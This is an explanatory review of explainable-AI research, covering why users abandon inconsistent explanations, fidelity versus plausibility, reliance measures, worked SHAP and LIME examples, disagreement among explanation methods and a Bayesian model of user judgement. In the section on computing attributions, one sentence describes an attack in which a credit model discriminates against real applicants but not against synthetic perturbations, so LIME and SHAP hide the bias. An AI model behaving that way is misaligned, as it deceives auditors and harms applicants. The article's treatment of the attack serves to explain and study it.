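# When an AI explanation seems inconsistent: why users drop it, what they rely on instead, and how trust changes

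## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what relying on it means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Before the field had that name, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn from data and have no such rules to list, so a second program often has to construct an explanation afterwards, by probing the model or approximating it with something simpler. Doctors, lenders and others who use AI to help them make decisions then see an answer with some explanation of how it was produced, and they have to decide how to use both.

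Suppose a bank's screening model recommends that a loan officer decline an application. A chart below the recommendation shows the reasons, and its longest bar, in red, is labeled "employment stability", meaning that this factor counted heavily against the applicant. But the applicant's file shows eleven years with one employer. The officer has encountered an apparent inconsistency, which is a user's impression, possibly mistaken, that an explanation contradicts itself, the model's answer, the facts of the case, another explanation or what the user already believes.

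The same red bar could appear for several reasons. The model may never have used employment at all, and the explaining program wrongly reported that it did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses this fault as its credit-scoring example of an unfaithful explanation. Or the model may have used employment, but the bank's database holds eleven months where it should hold eleven years. The chart would then correctly show how the model used a wrong figure. Or nothing may be wrong, and the model has learned from past loans that long service in a shrinking local industry is associated with default, which had not occurred to the officer.

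If the officer stops using the chart, that is abandonment, and whatever the officer uses instead is a fallback rule. One such rule is "Long service and a clean payment record, so approve." Another is "The computer is usually right, so decline." An officer who applies the second rule has abandoned the explanation but accepted the computer's answer.

### Kinds of explanation

The officer's chart is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Two well-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recommended change of medication, with scores of +0.12 for age,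 −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. For images, the scores become a coloured overlay, called a saliency map, that highlights the pixels that mattered most.

A rule states conditions under which the model gives its answer, such as declining anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income. An explanation by similar examples shows past cases that the model treats as close to the present one. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), people saw a photograph of a bird, the AI's identification and the three most similar pictures from the training data. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the applicant would have got the loan with $200 more income.

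Another type of explanation is the written justification, in which a language model gives reasons in ordinary sentences. These read the most like a person's explanation, but they have the weakest built-in link to the model's workings. A model trained on human explanations learns to produce convincing ones, with no guarantee that they match what drove the answer.

How useful any of these is to a reader depends partly on what people expect of explanations in general. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed the philosophy and psychology of explanation and concluded that people ask contrastive questions (why decline rather than approve?), want one or two causes picked out of many, and treat explaining as a social exchange, fitted to what the listener already knows. A chart of forty scores meets none of these expectations, while a counterfactual comes closer because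 it includes a contrast.

### Fidelity, factual accuracy and plausibility

Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". An explanation can answer one well and the other badly. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's output. Factual accuracy is whether its statements about the case or the world are true, whatever the model did internally. In the loan example, the chart that cites a feature the model never used lacks fidelity, while the chart built on the mistyped employment record has fidelity but lacks factual accuracy.

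Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, and it guarantees neither of the other two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn about a case in which a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but untrue account of how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an account that baffles the judge, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

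Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Its users would do well, because the highlighted punctuation would look implausible and lead them to reject the wrong answers. Yet every explanation would be false as a description of the model. Users' approval of an explanation, or their success with it, therefore cannot establish its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge fidelity themselves, because anyone who could see what drove the model would not need the explanation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) offers experimental support for distinguishing plausibility from fidelity. It found that training methods which made a model's explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently.

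Fidelity is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Meske and colleagues sensibly argue that omitting minor factors may be acceptable, but that citing a factor the model did not use misrepresents the model.

Studies use these terms inconsistently, and "correct explanation" is the most likely to mislead. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean fidelity. They simulated a classifier of time series, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined the classification, and they defined correctness as the overlap between that stretch and the highlighted one. Morrison and colleagues instead counted a written explanation as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI had named. Mentioning the grey head of a cerulean warbler was incorrect because cerulean warblers do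 not have grey heads, regardless of what the model had picked up on in the photograph. By the same standard, an AI that mistook another bird for a Bewick's wren but described Bewick's wrens accurately gave a correct explanation of a wrong answer. This sense is closer to factual accuracy, but about the named species rather than the bird in the picture. A finding about "incorrect explanations" in one sense can't be assumed to hold for the other.

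Baer and colleagues tested understanding by forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the AI's output. Correct predictions show that people understand the model, but not whether the model is any good. A loan officer who can predict which applicants the screening model will decline understands it, even if half of those applicants would have repaid.

### Trust and reliance

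Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's answer when making a decision. Either can occur without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

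People's stated trust in an AI can be a weak guide to how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice, and about 7 percent of the variation in how often they used its explanations. A study that reports only trust scores therefore leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

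Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, not the user. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observe that XAI researchers often assume explanations should increase trust. They object that explanations can also expose wrong answers, and that an explanation that does this well may well lower trust. They also suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension rather than as the absence of trust. The loan officer could expect the screener to be helpful overall and still read every recommendation with suspicion, which may be the healthiest combination.

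### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A straightforward way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final decisions match the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that about ten of the 22 studies they reviewed measured reliance this way.

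People often agree with the AI before seeing its advice. If the officer would have declined the application anyway, a final decision to decline is not evidence of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. They exclude cases where the first decision matches the advice and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right decision, out of those where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept the right decision, out of those where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong.

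Here are 100 invented loan decisions, first with the screener's advice alone and then with an explanation added.

| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Number of decisions | Right at the end, advice alone | Right at the end, advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
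| Total | | 100 | 77 | 78 |

With advice alone, the officer switched to the right answer in 8 of the 20 cases where they started out wrong and the advice was right, so RAIR is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. They kept their answer in 9 of the 12 cases where they started out right and the advice was wrong, so RSR is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent. By the simple count, the officer followed right advice in 68 of 80 cases, but in 60 of those they had already chosen the right answer before seeing the advice. The simple count also includes 11 wrong decisions that matched wrong advice, but the officer switched to the wrong answer after seeing the advice in only 3 of them.

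Adding the explanation raises RAIR to 60 percent and lowers RSR to 50 percent. Accuracy barely changes, rising from 77 to 78 percent, even though the officer now gives in to wrong advice twice as often, so a single number is not enough to describe reliance. This pattern is realistic. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations by example raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

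For these 100 decisions, the number of correct final decisions is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 12 × RSR. An officer who always follows the screener gets 80 right, one who always ignores it gets 72, and one with perfect discernment gets 92. Schemmer and colleagues propose a demanding threshold, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Neither column meets this threshold, since the screener alone would get 80 right.

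The ratios require a recorded first decision, which an officer who sees the recommendation on opening the file never makes. They also leave out the 8 cases where the officer and the AI were both wrong, although a strange-looking explanation might help in those cases by making the officer reconsider the shared mistake. A less common approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in two studies and call the dominance view, does classify such cases. Morrison and colleagues split each ratio by whether the explanation was correct, so switching to correct advice because of an incorrect explanation is a separate category.

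### Three levels of abandonment

In the narrowest sense, abandonment means dropping a single explanation. The officer looks at the red bar, concludes that it is nonsense, and decides that application by a fallback rule. The officer then considers the next application afresh, including its chart.

A user can also drop the answer along with the explanation. One participant in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of people using a bird-identification app, would not believe the AI's output if the explanation mentioned red feathers that were not in the photo. Whether this is wise depends on where the error arose. If the model responded to red feathers that are not there, the user has good reason to doubt its answer. If the error came from the program that generates the explanation, the identification may still be correct, and rejecting it would then be underreliance.

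In the broadest case, the user stops reading explanations altogether. Meske and colleagues observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and their field notes describe users who stop reading long texts after the first sentence and who want only the main point on busy shifts. None of them had found an error in an explanation. They stopped reading because they were tired and the texts were long, and a person who has stopped reading will miss good explanations too.

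These levels are hard to tell apart in data on reliance. An officer who finds the chart absurd but declines anyway leaves the same record as one who finds it convincing or one who never looks at it. Researchers have to measure use of the explanation separately from agreement with the answer, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* did. They also need a third measure for use of the underlying evidence.

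### The puzzle

A bad explanation often fails to reveal that the AI's answer is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that explanations have rarely improved joint performance as hoped. Earlier work reviewed in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no detectable difference between right and wrong advice in how explanations affected whether people followed the AI. The evidence is mixed, though, since Schemmer and colleagues saw RAIR rise from 30 to 39 percent with explanations, with no significant change in RSR.

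Still, some users, like the loan officer, notice that the reasons make no sense, set them aside and decide for themselves. This may be partly because they doubted the AI's answer to begin with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, which would leave mostly doubters to read it critically. Averages can hide these users. If explanations lead seven in ten officers to follow the screener more and the other three to stop following it, a study can still report a modest overall rise in reliance.

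## How explanations come to be unfaithful or to contradict each other

To explain a loan decision without examining the model's internals, a program runs the model on altered versions of the application, records how the output changes, and condenses the results into one number per feature. This process loses some information, and it requires the program's designers to make choices that don't appear on the chart the loan officer sees. Two programs built on different choices can give different reasons for the same decision, even if neither has a bug.

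### From the model's output to a list of scores

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A credit model scores applicants, with higher scores meaning a greater risk of default. One declined applicant has four problems. Missed payments add 3 points to the score, and a run of recent credit applications adds 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points together, but nothing if only one is present. The applicant therefore scores 9.5 points more than an approved reference applicant with none of these problems.

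SHAP divides up the 9.5 points with the Shapley value, a formula from 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It works like this:

1. Start with the reference applicant.
2. Change the features to the declined applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each change raises the score.
3. Do this for every possible order of the features, and average each feature's contributions.

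Missed payments add 3 points in every order, so they score 3, and recent applications score 2.5. A short credit history adds 4 points if heavy credit use is already in place and nothing if it isn't. Each of the two comes after the other in half of the orders, so each averages 2. The four scores add up to 9.5. In symbols, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

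where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the declined applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

LIME instead generates many variants of the application, runs the model on each, gives more weight to variants that resemble the real application, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum become the bars on the chart. Suppose a simplified LIME tries every combination of the four features and halves a variant's weight for each feature it replaces. Credit history's bar is then 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, because two thirds of the weight falls on variants that keep the heavy credit use. If each replacement instead cuts the weight to a tenth, variants close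 to the real application count for more and the bar rises to about 3.6. A third method replaces one feature at a time in the real application and records how far the model's score falls. It gives both credit history and credit use the full 4, because replacing either one removes their joint effect.

| Feature | SHAP | LIME, wide neighbourhood | LIME, narrow neighbourhood | One-at-a-time replacement |
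|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Heavy credit use | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Each column is a correct answer to some question about the model, but none shows that credit history and credit use matter only in combination. A list with one score per feature cannot represent this. That is the basic reason an attribution only approximates a complex model.

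Computing the scores introduces further error. An exact Shapley calculation for d features needs 2ᵈ evaluations, which is over a million for 20 features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that point. Most programs therefore sample some of the combinations and estimate the rest, although models made of decision trees have a fast exact method. Mixing two people's values can also produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data included no one like that, so the model's output there is extrapolation. The paper describes an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial variants, so LIME and SHAP produce explanations that don't show the discrimination.

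Methods that use the model's internals have other problems. Many use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.034, so a gradient method scores the model's only feature as almost irrelevant. They also cite a test of guided backpropagation, a way of drawing saliency maps. When researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, the maps looked much the same, so they can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

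### Measuring fidelity

For most real models, nobody has the true explanation to compare against, so researchers use indirect tests. Most of these measure either how the output changes when features are removed or how much the explanation overlaps with a region the researchers believe is correct.

The removal tests start from the features the explanation ranks highest. If R is that set, x is the case and s is the model's score, two common measures are

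comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the important features lowers the score a lot, and low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those features preserves most of the score. For the declined applicant, the two measures conflict. SHAP ranks missed payments first, and removing them lowers the score by 3. One-at-a-time replacement ranks credit history first (tied with credit use), and removing it lowers the score by 4, so this method does better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only missed payments preserves 3 of the 9.5 points, while keeping only the short credit history preserves none, so SHAP does better on sufficiency. If each method's top two features are used instead, SHAP does better on both measures.

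Another measure, infidelity, also tests the sizes of the scores. It is the average squared gap between the change the scores predict when some features change and the change that actually occurs. When credit history alone is removed, one-at-a-time replacement correctly predicts a fall of 4, while SHAP predicts 2. When credit history and credit use are removed together, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 4, while one-at-a-time replacement predicts 8. Which method has the lower infidelity therefore depends on how often the tester tries each removal.

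Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because a list of important features is ambiguous, not because of measurement error. The list could mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and each measure tests one reading. That seems right, so the claim that an explanation has high fidelity is incomplete until someone says which reading they tested.

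The usual test for image explanations is deletion, which replaces pixels from the most to the least highlighted and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Insertion instead adds highlighted pixels to a blank or blurred picture. Both need a filler for the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed with the filler. They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if the filler is zero and a different group if it is random noise. Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a bad reason, since 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are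 enough along that particular sequence of pictures.

One remedy is to retrain the model after removing the features, so that inputs with gaps no longer differ from its training data. If the explanation identified important features, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing random ones. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it means testing newly trained models rather than the one that made the decision.

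The overlap tests ask how much of the explanation falls in the right place. One of them, relevance mass accuracy, is

attribution inside the true region ÷ total attribution

so a saliency map with 18 percent of its heat inside a tumour scores 18 percent. Another, the pointing game, counts how often the single hottest pixel lands inside. These are good measures of fidelity when the researcher knows what the model used, for instance after planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model took it. Even with artificial data, Baer and colleagues warn, high accuracy does not guarantee that a trained model relies on the intended feature. (Their own study, with its simulated classifier, avoided this problem and found that lower overlap hurt people's understanding, though not at every step.) With real data the "true region" is usually where an expert thinks the evidence is, and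 the model may have looked elsewhere.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices, with and without an extra training objective meant to keep saliency maps consistent when the picture is flipped or cropped. On the localization tests, the extra objective raised the pointing-game score from 27 to 36 percent and relevance mass accuracy from 11 to 18 percent. On the removal tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and a third measure stayed the same. A radiologist would probably prefer the new maps, but these results don't consistently show that the maps describe the model better.

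For pituitary tumours, both of Akter and colleagues' models were over 94 percent accurate, but the hottest pixel on the explanation maps fell inside the tumour less than 13 percent of the time. The maps may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately shown that the models were using the wrong evidence. The overlap score would be low in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true. Earlier work on the same dataset had found that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice someone chose to represent the patient.

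### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned the first of these into a formula, called feature agreement:

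number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

For the declined applicant, the top three features under one-at-a-time replacement are credit history, credit use and missed payments. SHAP ranks missed payments first and recent applications second, with credit history and credit use tied for third. Whichever of those two takes third place, the lists share two features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, a stricter measure that counts only features in the same position in both lists, is zero. Feature agreement on the top two is also zero, because the lists have no features in common there.

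Those top-two lists could matter to the applicant because US lenders that turn someone down must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley scores. A letter with two reasons would cite missed payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the cited reasons. If that entry were a mistake, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it. One-at-a-time replacement would identify the credit-use entry, but it fails when a model adds a penalty if *either* of two problems is present and the applicant has both. Fixing one problem leaves the penalty in place, so the method gives both a score of zero.

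Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network predicting reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on news text, where most pairs had rank agreement below 0.1. On images divided into a few large segments, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods working pixel by pixel had a correlation of almost zero.

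In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, so they were choosing by plausibility. Fourteen had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed using measures such as fidelity. The paper reports that 86 percent had no principled approach, which is a poor result for specialists but represents only 12 of 14 people.

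Later work partly explains these conflicts. *GRANITE* (2026) traces them to how a method fills in absent features and how it credits interactions. The SHAP and one-at-a-time columns differ because the two methods credit interactions differently. The values used for absent features can also change the scores. If SHAP used a different approved applicant as its reference, one who also had a short credit history, credit history would score 0, because the two applicants don't differ on it, and credit use would score 4 and move from the bottom of the list to the top. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, and conclude that both answers are valid for their own comparison. For a loan refusal, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval cutoff, since the applicant wants to know what separated them from people who were only just approved.

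The settings of a single method can matter as much as the choice of method, as the two LIME columns show. So can the choice of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using SHAP throughout. In about 35 percent of them, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the conflicts arose mainly between types, such as decision trees and linear models. These models matched on the yes-or-no outcome, which leaves room for them to reach it differently, so both explanations may have fidelity. A bank that replaced its screener with an equally accurate one of another type could find that its decisions stayed the same and its stated reasons changed. (Language models that write out their explanations can also contradict themselves within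 the text, which is a separate problem.)

### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed this kind of conflict to seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. They used a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may set off the hospital's deterioration alarm. In online interviews, the clinicians looked at two scenarios built from real hospital data. Each scenario included vital signs, diagnoses and the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. Both alerts were correct. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign but ranked it differently.

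As a group, the clinicians did not see the conflict as a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor could think of many cases in which different evidence had led to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then work out what was happening with the patient. Twelve of the 14 treated explanations as one consideration among many and as a prompt to review the patient, which they would do whichever list was on the screen.

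However, twelve of them said in some form that their trust depended partly on whether the content agreed with their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred the second method's list because "it fits with my ground truth", and another worried that information out of context could leave a clinician less certain.

This is only partly reassuring. Because every alert was correct, the study can't show what clinicians would do with conflicting explanations of a false alarm, and it recorded what they said about a prototype, not what they did on a ward. Rahman and colleagues also judged the explanations by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm, which checks whether they describe the patient correctly. But the model was predicting hours ahead and may have used something else, in which case the list that looked wrong could have been more faithful to the model.

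### Four reasons an explanation can look wrong

How the loan officer should respond to the odd red bar for employment stability depends on its cause. If the explanation doesn't accurately reflect how the model works, the officer should ignore the chart and judge the recommendation by the file and the model's track record.

The chart may instead be faithful to a flawed model, as when a saliency map highlights an area outside the tumour because the classifier learned to rely on which slice was chosen. The officer should then decide the case on other evidence and report the fault, because the model will make the same mistake on other applicants. If the fault is a wrong database entry, someone should correct it and rerun the model.

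Alternatively, the officer may be wrong about what long service predicts. In that case, the officer should learn from the explanation, ideally after checking repayment records. A senior doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study described doing something similar, saying that a plausible explanation would force a rethink.

Finally, the officer may have misread the format. They might take SHAP's score of 2 for credit history to mean that fixing the history would lower the risk score by 2, when it would lower it by 4. Sarpong and Commey found similar misreadings even in published research. Colours can also mislead. Red on the officer's chart marks a factor that counted against the applicant, but in Krishna and colleagues' survey it marked one that counted against the prediction. If the prediction is high risk, such a factor is in the person's favour. Before judging the explanation, the officer needs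 to find out what the bars measure and who the reference applicant is.

All four possibilities produce the same red bar. The officer would have to change the employment entry and see whether the output moves to tell an unfaithful explanation from a flawed model. Few officers can do that, and one change can mislead, as the either-or penalty shows. Telling a flawed model from a mistaken officer requires repayment records for many similar applicants, which no single file contains. A second explanation from another method is of limited help. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks, but adds that methods that closely agree can all be wrong. The officer therefore has to judge the bar by how odd it looks, which depends on what the officer expected.

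## How users judge an explanation against their own expectations

The loan officer who finds the red bar for employment stability odd must have some idea of what a sensible chart would have shown. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed that this idea comes from people's starting assumption that the AI decides as they would. In their theory, people compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose explanation it most resembles.

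The theory covers a user who sees a saliency map but not the AI's answer, and has to predict that answer. This situation is narrower than the loan officer's, but simple enough to put into equations and test.

### Assuming that the AI thinks alike

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that measured the starting assumption, which psychologists call belief projection. In it, 76 people looked at photographs and predicted which of two labels an image classifier had chosen, without seeing an explanation. They predicted correctly 85 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Random guessing would have given 50 percent in both cases, so people were mostly naming what they saw in the picture themselves. The more familiar the categories were,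 the better people predicted the classifier's right answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes.

People could produce these results just by believing that image classifiers are accurate. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so expecting the AI to be right and expecting it to agree with them lead to the same prediction. Questions without a right answer can separate the two expectations. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had chosen when told to act for a human user. People gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. On all nine questions, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's.

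People also projected their individual tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average typically predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. He and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI tools reduced this. When they asked another 300 people to predict other humans' choices, the projection was about the same size, which fits the idea that people model an AI much as they model each other.

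### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Imagine a photograph of a barn with a flagpole beside it. A user has to predict whether the classifier labelled it "barn" or "flagpole", and sees a saliency map but not the answer. Yang and colleagues describe the user's reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, c is a label and e is the saliency map. The prior, P(c | x), is the probability, in the user's view before seeing the map, that the AI chose label c. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how probable it is that the user would have given this map as the explanation for c. The sum runs over every possible label c′ and makes the final probabilities add up to one. The posterior, P(c | e, x), is how probable the user thinks it is that the AI chose c after seeing the map.

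The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the user's own:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − s_c) ]

The term s_c is the similarity between the AI's map and the one the user would have drawn for label c. The positive number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar.

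For the similarity itself, Yang and colleagues use the cosine formula:

s_c = Σ eᵢmᵢ ÷ ( √Σeᵢ² × √Σmᵢ² )

where eᵢ is the heat of the AI's map at pixel i, and mᵢ is the heat at that pixel of the map the user would have drawn for c. The result is 1 if the two maps spread their heat in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

With only two labels, A and B, we can divide the equation for A by the equation for B. The sum cancels, as do λ and exp(−λ), which leaves

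P(A | e, x) ÷ P(B | e, x) = [ P(A | x) ÷ P(B | x) ] × exp[ λ (s_A − s_B) ]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the *difference* between the two similarities.

As a numerical example, suppose the picture has three regions (barn, pole and sky), each treated as a single pixel, and λ is 3. The user would highlight only the barn to explain "barn" and only the pole to explain "flagpole". Before seeing the map, the user is 80 percent sure the AI said "barn", which is odds of 4 to 1.

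Suppose the AI's map has a heat of 0.28 on the barn, 0.96 on the pole and none on the sky. Its similarity is 0.28 to the user's barn map and 0.96 to the flagpole map. With λ at 3, the new odds are 4 × exp[3 × (0.28 − 0.96)], or 4 × 0.13 = 0.52, so the user's confidence in "barn" falls from 80 to 34 percent and the user no longer predicts "barn". With λ at 1, confidence would fall only to 67 percent, and the user would still predict "barn". If the user had started out 99 percent sure, confidence would fall only to 93 percent, even with λ at 3.

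Now suppose all the map's heat is on the sky. Its similarity to both of the user's maps is 0, so the factor is exp(0) = 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The map favours neither label, so the user again predicts "barn" with 80 percent confidence. This models falling back on one's own judgement, though the theory has no separate step in which the user decides that the map is nonsense and rejects it.

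A map with equal heat on the barn and the pole has no effect either, since its similarity to both of the user's maps is 0.71. Most people would react differently to these two maps, because one is sensible but uninformative and the other is absurd. The likelihoods reflect this, at 1.25 for the sensible map and 0.15 for the absurd one, whichever label we assume. But this difference cancels out in Bayes' rule, which only compares the labels with each other. A fuller theory could use it to describe how a map that fits no label makes the user suspect the explaining program or the classifier. The current theory can't distinguish abandoning an explanation from finding it uninformative. It also treats each picture separately, so it can't describe someone who permanently gives up on explanations.

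These equations do not include fidelity. The similarity s_c in effect measures plausibility, so a map that highlighted the pole because of an error in the explaining program would shift the user's judgment as much as a faithful map would. Users can tell from the comparison that something is odd, but not whether the cause is an unfaithful explanation, a flawed model, their own mistake or a misread format.

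### Predicting an image classifier

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs labelled by ResNet-50, an image classifier, which got 30 right and 59 wrong. For each photograph, people chose between the true label and one alternative. The alternative was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI had been right, a label it easily confused with the true one.

Different people supplied each part of the equation. A control group of 41 predicted the AI's label without seeing a saliency map, and their answers served as the prior. In a drawing experiment, 65 people circled the regions that mattered for the true label and 72 circled those that mattered for the alternative. Their averaged drawings stood in for the maps that users would imagine. Another 46 people saw the AI's saliency maps and predicted its labels, and the theory had to match their predictions. The researchers fitted only one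 number, λ.

Even after relaxing their preregistered threshold, Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true label because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. The original, stricter threshold gave nearly the same results.

They call the agreement between the user's prediction and the AI's actual label "fidelity". It describes how well the user predicts, not how truthful the explanation is, so "match rate" is a safer name. Their regression results imply these match rates:

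| | Without a saliency map | With a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86% | 83% |
| AI wrong | 33% | 47% |

The maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its right answers. Yang and colleagues think this is because an AI making a mistake has usually focused on something people would not expect, and the map shows this. But the AI sometimes relies on strange features when it is right too, and then the map leads people to expect a mistake. The match rate fell on 33 of the 89 images. Even with maps, people predicted fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

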